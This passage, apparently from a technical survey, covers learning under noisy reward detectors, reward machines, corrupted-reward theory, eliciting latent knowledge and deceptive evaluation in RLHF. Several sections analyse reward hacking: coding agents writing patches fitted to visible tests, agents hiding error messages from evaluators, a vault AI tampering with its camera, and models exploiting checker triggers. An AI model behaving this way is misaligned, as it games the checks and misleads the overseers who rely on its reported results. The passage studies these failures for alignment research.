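Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts can cause a different error, which is to count repeated readings as independent chances. Suppose the robot stands still for 20 steps and the detector gives a 10% probability of coffee each time. If the chances were independent, the probability of coffee at least once would be 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. But the robot's cell either has a coffee machine or doesn't, so if every reading repeats the same information, the probability is still 10%.

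Parac and colleagues show the same effect with the coffee sensor from the first section, which is correct with probability 0.65 when it fires. The table compares their step-by-step calculation with the correct answers under two assumptions about the sensor.

| Readings in one cell | Treated as separate chances | Correct if the sensor repeats its errors | Correct if each reading has a fresh error |
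|---|---|---|---|
| Fires once | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Fires twice | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.995 |
| Fires three times | 0.96 | 0.65 | Over 0.999 |
| Fires, then stays silent | 0.65 | Cannot happen | 0.02 |

After the first reading, the step-by-step calculation matches neither correct answer. In the last row it also fails to undo a mistake, because silence can't move the machine from Carrying to Start.

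### Three ways to track progress

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to estimate a reward machine's state. In one example, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot. It can't tell gold from iron pyrite and has only a probability that each cell contains gold.

With hard verdicts, the detector classifies each event as having happened or not, and the machine changes state accordingly. The robot counts a cell as gold if the probability of gold is at least one half. One cell contains pyrite but has a probability of 0.6, so after digging there the robot wrongly treats it as certain that it has gold.

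With independent belief updates, the robot keeps a probability for each state of the machine, called its belief. At each step it combines the previous belief with the new event probabilities. If it digs k times in a cell with a 30% chance of gold, the probability it assigns to having gold becomes 1 − 0.7^k. This reaches 51% after two digs, even though digging again in the same cell can't improve its actual chances.

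The third way is to train a model that predicts the machine's state from the whole history of observations and actions. Such a model can learn that two digs in one cell count as one.

| Method | What the designer must supply | Assumption | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard verdicts | A yes-or-no verdict for each event | The verdicts are right | One error corrupts all later states |
| Independent belief updates | A probability for each event | Each step is a separate chance | Repeated readings create false confidence |
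| Prediction from history | Usually, past episodes labelled with the machine's true states | The training episodes cover what the robot will do | Rare transitions have too few examples |

Li and colleagues also ask which methods could give the right probabilities for every history if the detector were as good as possible. All three could if the robot's observations reveal which events happened, but only prediction from history could if some events stay hidden. Hard verdicts can't express a probability of 50%, and independent updates can't lower the probability of an event after later evidence rules it out. Prediction from history can give the right probabilities almost by definition, since it may use any function of the history. The result doesn't show that training will find the right function.

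The methods were tested on four tasks. In the traffic task, the robot collects a package, brings it home and is penalised on arrival if it ran a red light. In the kitchen task, it must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. In the colour task, it must touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal.

| Task | Hard verdicts | Independent belief updates | Prediction from history |
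|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Digs up pyrite and leaves | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several cells, then leaves |
| Traffic | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Does the chores | Never enters the kitchen | Does the chores |
| Colour | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In the traffic task, the camera faces forward, so the robot can't see the light while reversing. The chance that the light is red is usually below half, so the hard verdict is "no violation".

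In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot can't check from outside. If it waits outside for ten steps, updates that treat the steps as independent put the probability of being done at 98% for each chore and 95% for all three. The true probability for all three is 4%. Hard verdicts happen to work here because one in three is below one half, so each chore is judged "not done" and the robot goes in.

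The colour task shows that a tracker can be inaccurate on random behaviour and still support a good policy. The detectors' outputs were uncertain only when the robot was at the edge of a pillar's range, and the trained robots moved closer than that.

An agent that used prediction from history learned about as fast as one that saw the true events, and reached a similar final reward. A network with memory but no reward machine made little progress on any task. For the gold task, however, the researchers wrote the history rule by hand, and it counted only the first dig in each cell. In the traffic and kitchen tasks, they kept retraining the detectors on the robot's own episodes, so those results don't show what happens when a detector goes out of date.

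The learner also received the true reward throughout training, so the detector's errors affected the robot's information about its progress but not its reward. These methods therefore suit a designer who has a trustworthy reward in a simulator or laboratory and needs a robot that can later work without it.

### Learning where events happen

A robot can avoid counting repeated readings as separate chances by keeping one probability for each event in each place. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) use this approach in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* for a robot that knows neither the reward machine nor where the events happen.

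Each visit to a cell updates the same running odds that it holds coffee. If the sensor's error rates are α = β = 0.20, a reading in which the sensor fires multiplies those odds by 4, and one in which it doesn't divides them by 4. The order of the readings doesn't affect the result. This calculation assumes that errors are independent across readings, that the designer knows the error rates, and that the layout stays the same between episodes.

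The robot rounds these probabilities to make a map, then looks for the smallest reward machine that reproduces every reward it has seen. If the probabilities later change enough, it discards the machine and starts again.

The rewards are correct, so they can reveal mistakes in the map. Suppose the sensor wrongly marks an obstacle on a clear route from the coffee to the office. That route gives a reward of 1, while another route through a real obstacle gives 0. Both produce the labels "coffee, obstacle, office", so no reward machine can fit both rewards. But the rewards cannot reveal a labelling error that does not affect any of them. If the task accepts either coffee or water, and the sensor mistakes water for coffee, a machine still fits every reward.

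Verginis and colleagues prove that the robot eventually learns the best policy if its map becomes correct after finitely many episodes. The proof also requires episodes of at least 10,239 steps for an office of ten cells and a machine with four states. In their floor-plan experiments, the robot learned the task with episodes limited to 1,000 steps, so the requirement looks much stricter than necessary.

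### Learning the machine from noisy traces

Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, introduced Prob-IRM, which learns a reward machine without first correcting the labels. Parac and colleagues extended it in October 2026 to continuous environments and neural-network policies. The extended version works as follows:

1. It uses the sensor's error rates and the event's base rate to convert each verdict into a posterior, the probability that the event happened.
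2. At the end of an episode, it has a noisy trace, a list of event probabilities for every step. It draws ten possible versions of what happened, deciding each event at random with its probability.
3. It labels each version with the episode's true outcome: success, failure or unfinished.
4. A logic-based search looks for the machine with the lowest total of size and penalties. The penalty for failing to explain a version grows with the number of times that version was drawn.
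5. The policy trains on the robot's observations and its belief about the machine's state.
6. If the machine predicts outcomes poorly, the method learns a new machine and restarts the policy.

Suppose a successful episode has one coffee reading with posterior 0.80 and one office reading with posterior 0.90. Then 72% of the draws contain coffee and then the office, 18% contain only the office, 8% contain only coffee, and 2% contain neither. A machine that requires coffee and then the office explains 72% of these draws, while one that requires only the office explains 90%.

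The method rejects the simpler machine because in other episodes the robot reached the office without coffee and did not succeed. It gives successes, failures and unfinished episodes equal total weight before counting duplicates, so that one common outcome doesn't dominate. It also adds examples generated by the previous machine, at a quarter of the usual weight, because a trained robot mostly repeats one good route and stops producing the failures needed for the search.

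If every route to the office passes the coffee machine, no such failures exist, and Prob-IRM learns the office-only reward machine. This is harmless in that building, but the reward machine would reward the wrong behaviour in another one.

To decide when to relearn, the method computes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that its final belief gave to the actual outcome. It relearns when the average exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical probability below 55%. It waits for a minimum number of episodes before relearning, and keeps the new machine only if it explains the examples better than the old one. In theory, the method can still alternate between machines forever. For example, if the task is "visit A or B" and the search penalizes an extra transition too heavily, the method can switch back and forth between a machine for A and a machine for B. This is unlikely in practice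 because each switch needs more episodes than the last.

### Rewards from the belief

At each step, the robot's reward is the increase in its belief that the machine is in Accepted, minus the increase in its belief that the machine is in Rejected. These rewards add up to the final belief in Accepted minus the final belief in Rejected. The true outcome is used in choosing the machine, but the policy's reward comes from the belief, so it has the drawbacks described earlier for rewarding the posterior of a single event.

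A second reward encourages partial progress through potential shaping, with a higher potential for machine states closer to Accepted. In a four-state machine with no shortcut, Start has potential 2, Carrying 3 and Accepted 4. A coffee reading of 0.65 raises the expected potential from 2 to 2.65, so the robot receives a bonus of roughly 0.65, ignoring the discount. The hand-written coffee machine has a shortcut for cells with both coffee and the office, so Start and Carrying both have potential 3, and fetching coffee earns no bonus.

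The accepted state ends the episode but has the highest potential instead of zero, so the usual guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't strictly apply. The leftover bonus encourages the learner to finish the task, which is harmless as long as the belief is right.

### Results by noise level

Parac and colleagues tested three office tasks and three tasks in which a ball must touch coloured balls, usually in a set order. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first event or events were noisy. The noise levels are posteriors, so a level of 0.8 means four in five firings are genuine.

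| Method | No noise | Posterior 0.9 | Posterior 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prob-IRM | Solves all six tasks | Solves all six | Solves five, and falls short on visiting four places in order |
| Learning a machine as if the labels were right | Solves five | Gets much worse | Gets much worse |
| Network with memory and no machine | Learns two tasks slowly and fails four | Same | Same |

Prob-IRM usually ended close to a policy trained with a correct hand-written machine, but took longer because it had to learn the machine first.

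When coffee is as rare as in the first section's example, a sensor has to be right 99.5% of the time to reach a posterior of 0.8. A sensor that is right 98% of the time, like the one that recorded a false coffee in 64% of episodes, has a posterior of only 0.48. The 2026 experiments don't cover that much noise. The 2024 version tested posteriors as low as 0.5, where the learner still learned the coffee task but did badly on the two harder ones.

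Longer sequences are harder too. With a posterior of 0.8, performance was high for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. If each event has one reading with that posterior, a draw contains all of them 51% of the time for three events and 33% for five.

Parać and colleagues also found that, when all the sensors were noisy, the method became unreliable below a posterior of about 0.75, and at 0.5 the runs didn't finish within 24 hours. In the 2026 version, Prob-IRM did better than the correct hand-written machine when all the sensors were noisy. Under the correct machine, small false probabilities of coffee and the office gradually raised the belief in Accepted, which ended episodes too early. The learned machine happened to build up that belief more slowly. A machine that describes the task correctly is therefore not always the best one for tracking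 it with poor sensors.

In the 2024 experiments, shaping helped more as noise increased, but in the 2026 experiments it helped by about the same amount at every noise level. Parac and colleagues attribute the change to collecting more episodes before learning the first machine.

Both versions also included a test in which an event counted as certain whenever its posterior exceeded a cut-off. When the posterior was 0.8, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every event, so the learner could learn nothing. Keeping a belief instead avoids choosing a cut-off.

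### If the outcome is uncertain too

Prob-IRM assumes that the robot has error-free information about when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. Parac and colleagues consider this reasonable when a human supervisor can judge the result. The assumption requires a correct label for every episode, which the coding company doesn't have. If the company wanted its agent to reproduce a bug and then fix it, the test suite would give the wrong result for the fix 10% to 20% of the time.

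Suppose the robot reaches the office in 1,000 episodes, and a fallible detector now reports success.

| | Success reported | No success reported |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee sensor fired | 400 | 100 |
| Coffee sensor silent | 100 | 400 |

At least four explanations fit these counts exactly:

- The task requires coffee, the success verdicts are right, and the coffee sensor is wrong 20% of the time.
- The task requires coffee, the coffee sensor is right, and the success verdicts are wrong 20% of the time.
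- Coffee is irrelevant and every episode succeeded, but the success detector misses 20% of successes when the coffee sensor fires and 80% when it is silent, perhaps because both use the same camera.
- The task forbids coffee, the coffee sensor is right, and the success verdicts are wrong 80% of the time.

If the success verdicts are certain and the designer knows the coffee sensor's error rates, only the first explanation remains. If the verdicts are uncertain, the robot can't tell whether the sensor or the success detector made the errors, whether coffee belongs to the task, or whether success and failure are swapped in the machine. This is the earlier identifiability problem, except that the rules of the task are also unknown.

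Uncertainty about when an episode ends adds another ambiguity. If the robot brings coffee to the office and sees no signal that it has finished, the detector may have missed the end of the episode, or the task may require something more.

The relearning rule would also stop working properly. Suppose a correct machine assigns a 1% probability to success in failed episodes, and the outcome detector has α = 0.20. Each false success adds 4.6 to the error score, so the average over failed episodes is above 0.9 and the method would keep trying to replace the machine even though it is correct.

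A designer who knew the coffee sensor's error rates could recover the success detector's error rates and reject the last three explanations, provided the success detector had constant error rates, independent of the sensor's, and a positive J. If the success detector's errors can depend on behaviour, the designer still can't tell whether the task requires coffee. The data would be the same if the task required coffee and the detector were perfect, or if the task didn't require coffee and the detector registered success only when the robot was carrying it.

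## Why the learner can pursue the verdict instead of the event

A learner can raise its reward by bringing about the event more often, or by switching to behaviour that makes the detector more likely to report the event without making the event itself more likely. The second method cannot work if the detector's error rates are the same for all behaviour. It can work when the detector is a test suite, because an agent that can read or guess the tests can write code that handles only those inputs.

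### Patches fitted to the visible tests

Suppose the coding agent has two methods. An honest repair fixes the bug 60% of the time and, at the suite's usual error rates, passes 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 62% of the time. A fitted patch returns the expected output for each visible test and does little else. It fixes the bug only 10% of the time, but the suite's false-alarm rate on such patches is 0.90. With the usual miss rate of 0.10, a fitted patch passes 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 90% of the time. A learner rewarded on verdicts therefore learns to write fitted patches, even though they fix a sixth as many bugs.

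An early audit would not reveal the problem. Suppose 1% of early attempts are fitted patches. Out of 1,000 attempts, the 990 honest repairs include 396 bad patches, of which 79 pass. The ten fitted patches include nine bad ones, of which eight pass. The overall α is therefore 87/405, or about 0.22, and J is still good at 0.68. A sample of 200 bad patches would contain four or five fitted ones, and the resulting interval for α would include the usual 0.20.

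Correcting the verdicts with these average rates makes the mistake worse. The estimated fix rate is (0.62 − 0.216)/0.684, or 59%, for honest repairs, which is nearly right, and (0.90 − 0.216)/0.684, or 100%, for fitted patches. Applying the same correction to both pass rates can't change their order. The table shows what the company would report if the agent moved towards fitted patches and nobody repeated the audit.

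| Share of fitted patches | True fix rate | Pass rate | Actual α | Fix rate after correction with the early audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 62% | 0.22 | 60% |
| 20% | 50% | 68% | 0.45 | 67% |
| 50% | 35% | 76% | 0.68 | 80% |
| 90% | 15% | 87% | 0.87 | 96% |

Using separate error rates for each method doesn't help here, though it corrected the ranking of small patches and module rewrites earlier. Fitted patches pass 90% of the time whatever their true fix rate, so J is 1 − 0.90 − 0.10 = 0, and the correction would divide by zero. The company needs clean labels for these patches, or tests that the agent hasn't fitted.

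### Why more verdicts do not help

Two rules might explain the rewards in those 1,000 attempts. The first, "the agent earns a reward when the tests pass", fits every case. The second, "the agent earns a reward when the bug is fixed", fails in about 147 cases, because the tests reject 60 good patches and pass 87 bad ones.

The second rule therefore needs an error model. The simplest model treats errors as random, occurring at the average rates found in the audit. With this model, the second rule gives the exact sequence of verdicts a probability of about one in 2⁵⁸⁴, while the first rule gives it a probability of 1 for someone who can predict the tests. Another 1,000 attempts would double the exponent. More data of the same kind thus strengthens the case for the proxy, the quantity that stands in for the intended one.

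A more detailed error model could list exactly which bad patches the test suite accepts and which good ones it rejects. The second rule would then fit perfectly too, but only because its error model reproduces the test suite, and the two rules would always predict the same verdicts. The proxy therefore fits the verdicts at least as well as "the bug is fixed" does, so any reason to prefer "the bug is fixed" has to come from something other than the verdicts.

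This argument assumes that the learner can predict some of the errors. If errors occur at random, as in most experiments with artificial noise, the learner has no pattern to exploit. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* notes that flipping whole groups less than half the time preserves the average direction of training, but that this follows from its flipping rule and does not hold for faulty checkers in general.

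A better fit also does not prove that a trained agent will follow the proxy. An agent that never tries a fitted patch gets no reward for one, and for many bugs, actually fixing the bug may be the easiest way to pass.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The designer might instead ask a model what happened. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the difficulty using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. The system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. A predictor that correctly forecasts the misleading video must hold some information about the swap, although the video doesn't show it.

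The designers add a reporter, a part that uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on scenes that people understand well enough to label. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those scenes:

- The direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

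The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training and differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice. Christiano and colleagues leave open which one training would find. Mistakes in the labels favor the simulator. If people mislabel five scenes out of 1,000, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while an accurate translator matches 995. The translator corresponds to "the bug is fixed" and the simulator to "the tests pass".

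Better labels help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the scene. The operator knows which of, say, 100 possible software weaknesses they used, while a viewer may not think of it. Training on these labels penalizes a reporter that answers as an ordinary viewer would, but not one that answers as a viewer who checks all 100 weaknesses would.

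AI assistants could teach people more about the world, and the reporter could then imitate the better-informed people, but it would still miss tampering that relies on something only the predictor has learned. In a third proposal, people adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos. That model might have no concept of a diamond, and then people couldn't use it to label anything.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that training must also favour the direct translator for some reason other than its accuracy on the labels. They deliberately use a strict standard and reject a proposal if they find a single plausible counterexample. Their argument therefore shows that these methods could fail, but not how often they would.

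In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this reasoning into theorems. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge code from an engineer's labels and later has to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. They call an agent honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and an evaluation simulator if it gives the evaluator's best guess.

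In their first theorem, the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. Every agent that earns the maximum reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator, because an honest agent loses reward at each mistake. In the second theorem, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that selects only for maximum training reward may still produce the simulator.

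The second result rules out certainty, but success is still possible. The result also doesn't rule out methods that use more than the agent's behaviour, such as inspecting its internal workings. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they set aside the missing-diamond problem from the third proposal.

### The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards

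Everitt and colleagues ask how badly a learner can do if the detector's errors may depend on the situation. Their corrupt-reward decision process adds a corruption function to an ordinary Markov decision process. In each state, this function converts the true reward, a number between 0 and 1, into the observed one. For example, if standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's reward sensor so that it always reads 1, the corruption function for the shower converts every true reward into 1.

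They measure a policy by its regret, which is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for the same world. Their theorem covers the class of worlds with every possible true reward and every possible corruption function. For any policy, the largest regret over this class is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. The proof pairs each world with its upside-down version from the first section, the mirror world. There each true reward r becomes 1 − r, and a reversed corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. A given policy therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and the rest takes four steps:

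1. If the policy's true rewards over t steps total G in the first world, they total t − G in the mirror world.
2. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can reach in the first world. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m.
3. The policy's regret is M − G in the first world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m.
4. At least one of the two regrets is therefore (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the first world, choosing the world with the largest M − m proves the theorem.

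In the coding example, we can treat each method's fix rate as its true reward. Honest repairs have a true reward of 0.60 and an observed reward of 0.62, while fitted patches have a true reward of 0.10 and an observed reward of 0.90. In the mirror world, the true rewards are 0.40 for honest repairs and 0.90 for fitted patches, so the observed reward for fitted patches is exactly right. The table shows the regret over 100 attempts.

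| Policy | Regret in the first world | Regret in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|
| Always make honest repairs | 0 | 50 |
| Always write fitted patches | 50 | 0 |
| Do each half the time | 25 | 25 |

No policy can keep its regret below 25 in both worlds.

The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumption about the errors. It doesn't show that real detectors make learning impossible, because the class of worlds it covers includes ones where the observed reward is unrelated to the true one. Everitt and colleagues call the result "not surprising" for this reason.

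A weak assumption may not be enough, however. Suppose the designer knows that, within each state, a higher true reward never lowers the observed one. This excludes the mirror world as constructed, because its corruption functions can turn a higher true reward into a lower observed one. But each state has only one true reward, so only one point of each corruption function affects what the learner observes. Other functions that meet the condition can produce the same observed rewards from the mirror world's true rewards. The designer therefore needs an assumption that links different states, such as constant error rates.

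Everitt and colleagues also study milder corruption, where the designer can guarantee that some states are safe and only a limited number of the others are corrupt. The learner can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Even so, two kinds of learner have almost the worst possible regret in a class of environments they construct with at most two corrupt states. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the long-run loss is 0.99 per step.

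One of the two learners maximises the observed reward. The other uses Bayes' rule to infer which states are corrupt, and maximises the expected true reward. After exploring, it settles on the state that seems best. But the class of possible worlds includes one that produces the same observations, where that state has the lowest true reward and a state that looked worst has the highest. This is the worst case over worlds, and the Bayesian learner still makes the best available choice on average over its own beliefs. The proposed remedies, which are feedback on a state from other states and partly random choices, again rely on limits to the corruption.

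One label known to be correct can sometimes distinguish between two explanations that fit the same reports. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) describes a game with two buttons, one of which pays a point. After four rounds, the reported results reverse. Either the payouts have swapped and the reporter is honest, or the payouts are unchanged and the reporter has started to invert every result. Checking one later round shows which is true, because under the rules a reporter who starts lying lies in every round from then on.

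Language models used this check unevenly. Qwen2.5-72B caught the lying reporter every time, but it also accused an honest reporter in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. The models had to answer with a single letter, so the test gives little indication of how they would do if they could write out their reasoning first. The coding company also lacks the game's helpful rule, so a clean label for an honest repair gives it no information about the suite's errors on fitted patches.

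### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A human evaluator can cause the same problem by judging an attempt from incomplete evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of attempts, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the learner maximises that model's score. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the evaluators see only a log.

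In their model, the evaluator has a belief about what might have produced each log, and judges the log by the average value of those possibilities. Training therefore maximises how good the attempts look, the apparent value, instead of their true value. An attempt has an overestimation error if it looks better than it is and an underestimation error if it looks worse. Averaged over a policy's attempts,

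apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose the policy that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the policy that is truly best. It must then have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation and the decrease in underestimation overjustification. They prove that at least one occurs whenever a given attempt always produces the same log.

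Deceptive inflation requires no intention to deceive, so fitted patches qualify if we treat the tests as the evaluator. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, point out that a worse policy can look best only if its extra evaluation error is at least as large as the true value it loses. Fitted patches look 0.80 better than they are, and honest repairs look 0.02 better. The difference of 0.78 is larger than the 0.50 of true value that fitted patches lose.

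Overjustification is harder to recognise because the evaluator becomes better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Their main example is an agent that installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also hide error messages, which subtracts another 1 if the installation fails. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver, as it would if the agent had stopped after installing it. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees such a log thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely.

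| Action after installing the driver | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The evaluator scores a visible failure at −4 but a hidden one at −2, because it considers stopping (1) and a hidden failure (−5) equally likely. The agent therefore learns to hide failures. It would stop doing so if the evaluator thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely.

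The evaluator's 50% estimate may have been accurate for the agent's early attempts. Once the agent always tries CUDA with errors hidden, every log that shows only the driver comes from a hidden failure, so the estimate should be 100%. The evaluator's belief, like the coffee sensor's posterior in the first section, depends on a base rate that training changes. Lang and colleagues note that apparent and true value would be equal if the evaluator knew the current policy and reasoned perfectly about it.

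A more suspicious evaluator can lead the agent to a worse choice. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely. Stopping is the best choice, with a true value of 1, but the evaluator estimates its value at −4.4. To show that it is hiding nothing, the agent instead attempts an installation with errors visible, a harmful action that the evaluator correctly values at −2.5.

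Evaluators' other beliefs also affect their verdicts. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. *RLHS* (2025) deals with evaluators who mispredict an interaction's later consequences, a problem that a complete log would not solve.

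### When knowing the evaluator's beliefs is enough

If the designer knows what the evaluator believes after seeing each log, they can try to work backwards from the feedback to the true values. Lang and colleagues prove how much uncertainty remains. Two sets of values for the attempts produce the same feedback exactly when, apart from a constant, their difference meets two conditions:

- It averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every log.
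- Some assignment of rewards to individual states can produce it.

In the paper's notation, the differences that meet both conditions form the set ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where the matrix **B** converts the values of attempts into apparent values and **Γ** converts rewards for states into values of attempts. If this set contains only zero, the feedback determines every value up to a constant, and so determines the best policy.

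This happens in the second example, where an agent installs Python and can then install the NumPy library. A successful installation normally leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. With a verbose option, a successful installation produces a log that proves it worked, but the log is long and the evaluator dislikes that. If success is worth 5, failure −1 and the long log −1, and the installation has a 50% chance of success, then a quiet installation is worth 2.0 more than stopping and a verbose one 1.5 more.

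An evaluator who thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success values it at 0.5. The quiet installation then appears to be worth −0.25, so the agent chooses the verbose one, which is overjustification. A designer who knows the evaluator's 10% estimate can correct this. Comparisons between other logs determine the value of stopping, because the same states occur in them. The silent log is worth 0.5 more than stopping, so a success must be worth 0.5/0.10 = 5. In experiments with simulated evaluators, a learner that accounted for the evaluator's belief chose the quiet installation whether the evaluator was suspicious or trusting.

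The designer has to know the belief fairly accurately. If they assumed 20% instead of 10%, they would infer that a success is worth 2.5. The quiet installation would then seem worth 0.75, and the agent would choose the verbose one after all. Lang and colleagues prove that small enough errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred values, but an error of ten percentage points is too large here.

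In the CUDA example, even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs is not enough to determine the best policy. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hid errors. If the evaluator considers the two equally likely, the feedback reveals only their average value, which is 10. Both are actually worth 10, but the feedback would be identical if a success were worth 0 with errors left visible and 20 with errors hidden. With those values and a 50% chance of success, the expected value of hiding errors is 8, and that of leaving them visible is −1.5. The learner that took beliefs into account still hid errors in this setting. Recording which command the agent ran would remove this ambiguity, because the two kinds of success would then have different logs.

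Nobody can write down an evaluator's probability for every possible course of events in a realistic task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability. The evaluator's rating is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes that feature is present.

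Suppose an engineer rates a valid piece of code at 2 without noticing its vulnerability. If the engineer notices no vulnerability in any of the code they rate, the designer can't infer from the ratings how much the engineer dislikes vulnerabilities, because a reward that favours vulnerabilities would fit the ratings equally well. But suppose the engineer also rates a second piece of code with the same features, notices its vulnerability, and gives it −3. The difference shows that the engineer values a vulnerability at −5. The designer can then correct the first rating to −3, even though the engineer never noticed the vulnerability in that code.

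In general, the ratings determine the true values if combinations of the believed features can reproduce every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré also show that the designer doesn't need the evaluator's exact belief model. A broader model is enough if it can represent everything the exact one can and the ratings still leave no ambiguity. Broadening the model may increase the ambiguity and can never reduce it. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

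Li and colleagues object that these methods need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks in ordinary language. The correction in the last example also worked only because the designer knew that the first piece of code had a vulnerability and that the engineer had missed it. If a coding agent can invent new kinds of patch, the designer would need to know in advance which faults engineers will overlook in each kind.

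## What training shows when the learner can cause false alarms

Random errors mostly slow training down. False alarms set off by something in the learner's own output can do much more harm, because training can make that feature of the output more common. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that an error's harm depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the learner can find and repeat it. The evidence is one controlled study and a set of training runs in which learners found faults that nobody had planted.

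### Planted triggers in arithmetic

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers always knew the true success rate. They gave the checker one fault at a time and rewarded the models according to its verdicts. Some faults were random. Others depended on a harmless feature of the answer, called a trigger, such as a particular word. The table shows how often the trained models solved new problems on the first attempt.

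| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of all right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
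| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen3 lost about three points when a random half of all wrong answers were marked correct in training, but it lost nearly all of its points when the only wrong answers marked correct were those that contained one particular word.

The two words had different effects because the models learned a different way of answering along with each word. With "Certainly", they added a polite opening and then did the sum more or less as usual. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a program and made up the program's output. In both cases almost every answer soon earned the full reward, which left little to learn from, because GRPO and its variants learn from differences in reward within a group of answers.

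The "Certainly" model kept most of its ability. Given 16 attempts per problem, Qwen3 solved 90.0% of problems at least once, compared with 91.0% after training with a perfect checker. The "python" model solved 4.0%, down from 86.2% before training.

Misses did much less damage, even when very common. One checker rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 learned to mislead the program that identified the language. Both then learned arithmetic, but later than usual. A learner can't get around the misses this way if the checker rejects every answer to some type of problem, because then no change of style earns a reward.

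A checker that makes fewer false alarms at the start of training can still lead to a worse result. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer false alarms at the start than when it accepted them on both sides. But training ended with a lower true success rate, especially for OLMo3, probably because the one-sided fault pushed the model towards answers that were too high or too low.

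### Which triggers do damage

The researchers defined a trigger's conditional advantage to predict the damage. They scored a sample of answers with the perfect checker, standardised the scores within each group as GRPO does, and averaged them over the answers that contained the trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are better than average. They then trained one model for each of about 60 three-word phrases. The table shows four of these runs, with the product of the two measures added.

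| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Product | True success rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.033 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.011 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |

Gupta and Joshi summarise the results in a rule, that the damage follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. This product has a meaning of its own. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes how training changes the share of answers with a given trait. For a small update, it amounts to

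change in share ≈ step size × covariance of advantage and trait

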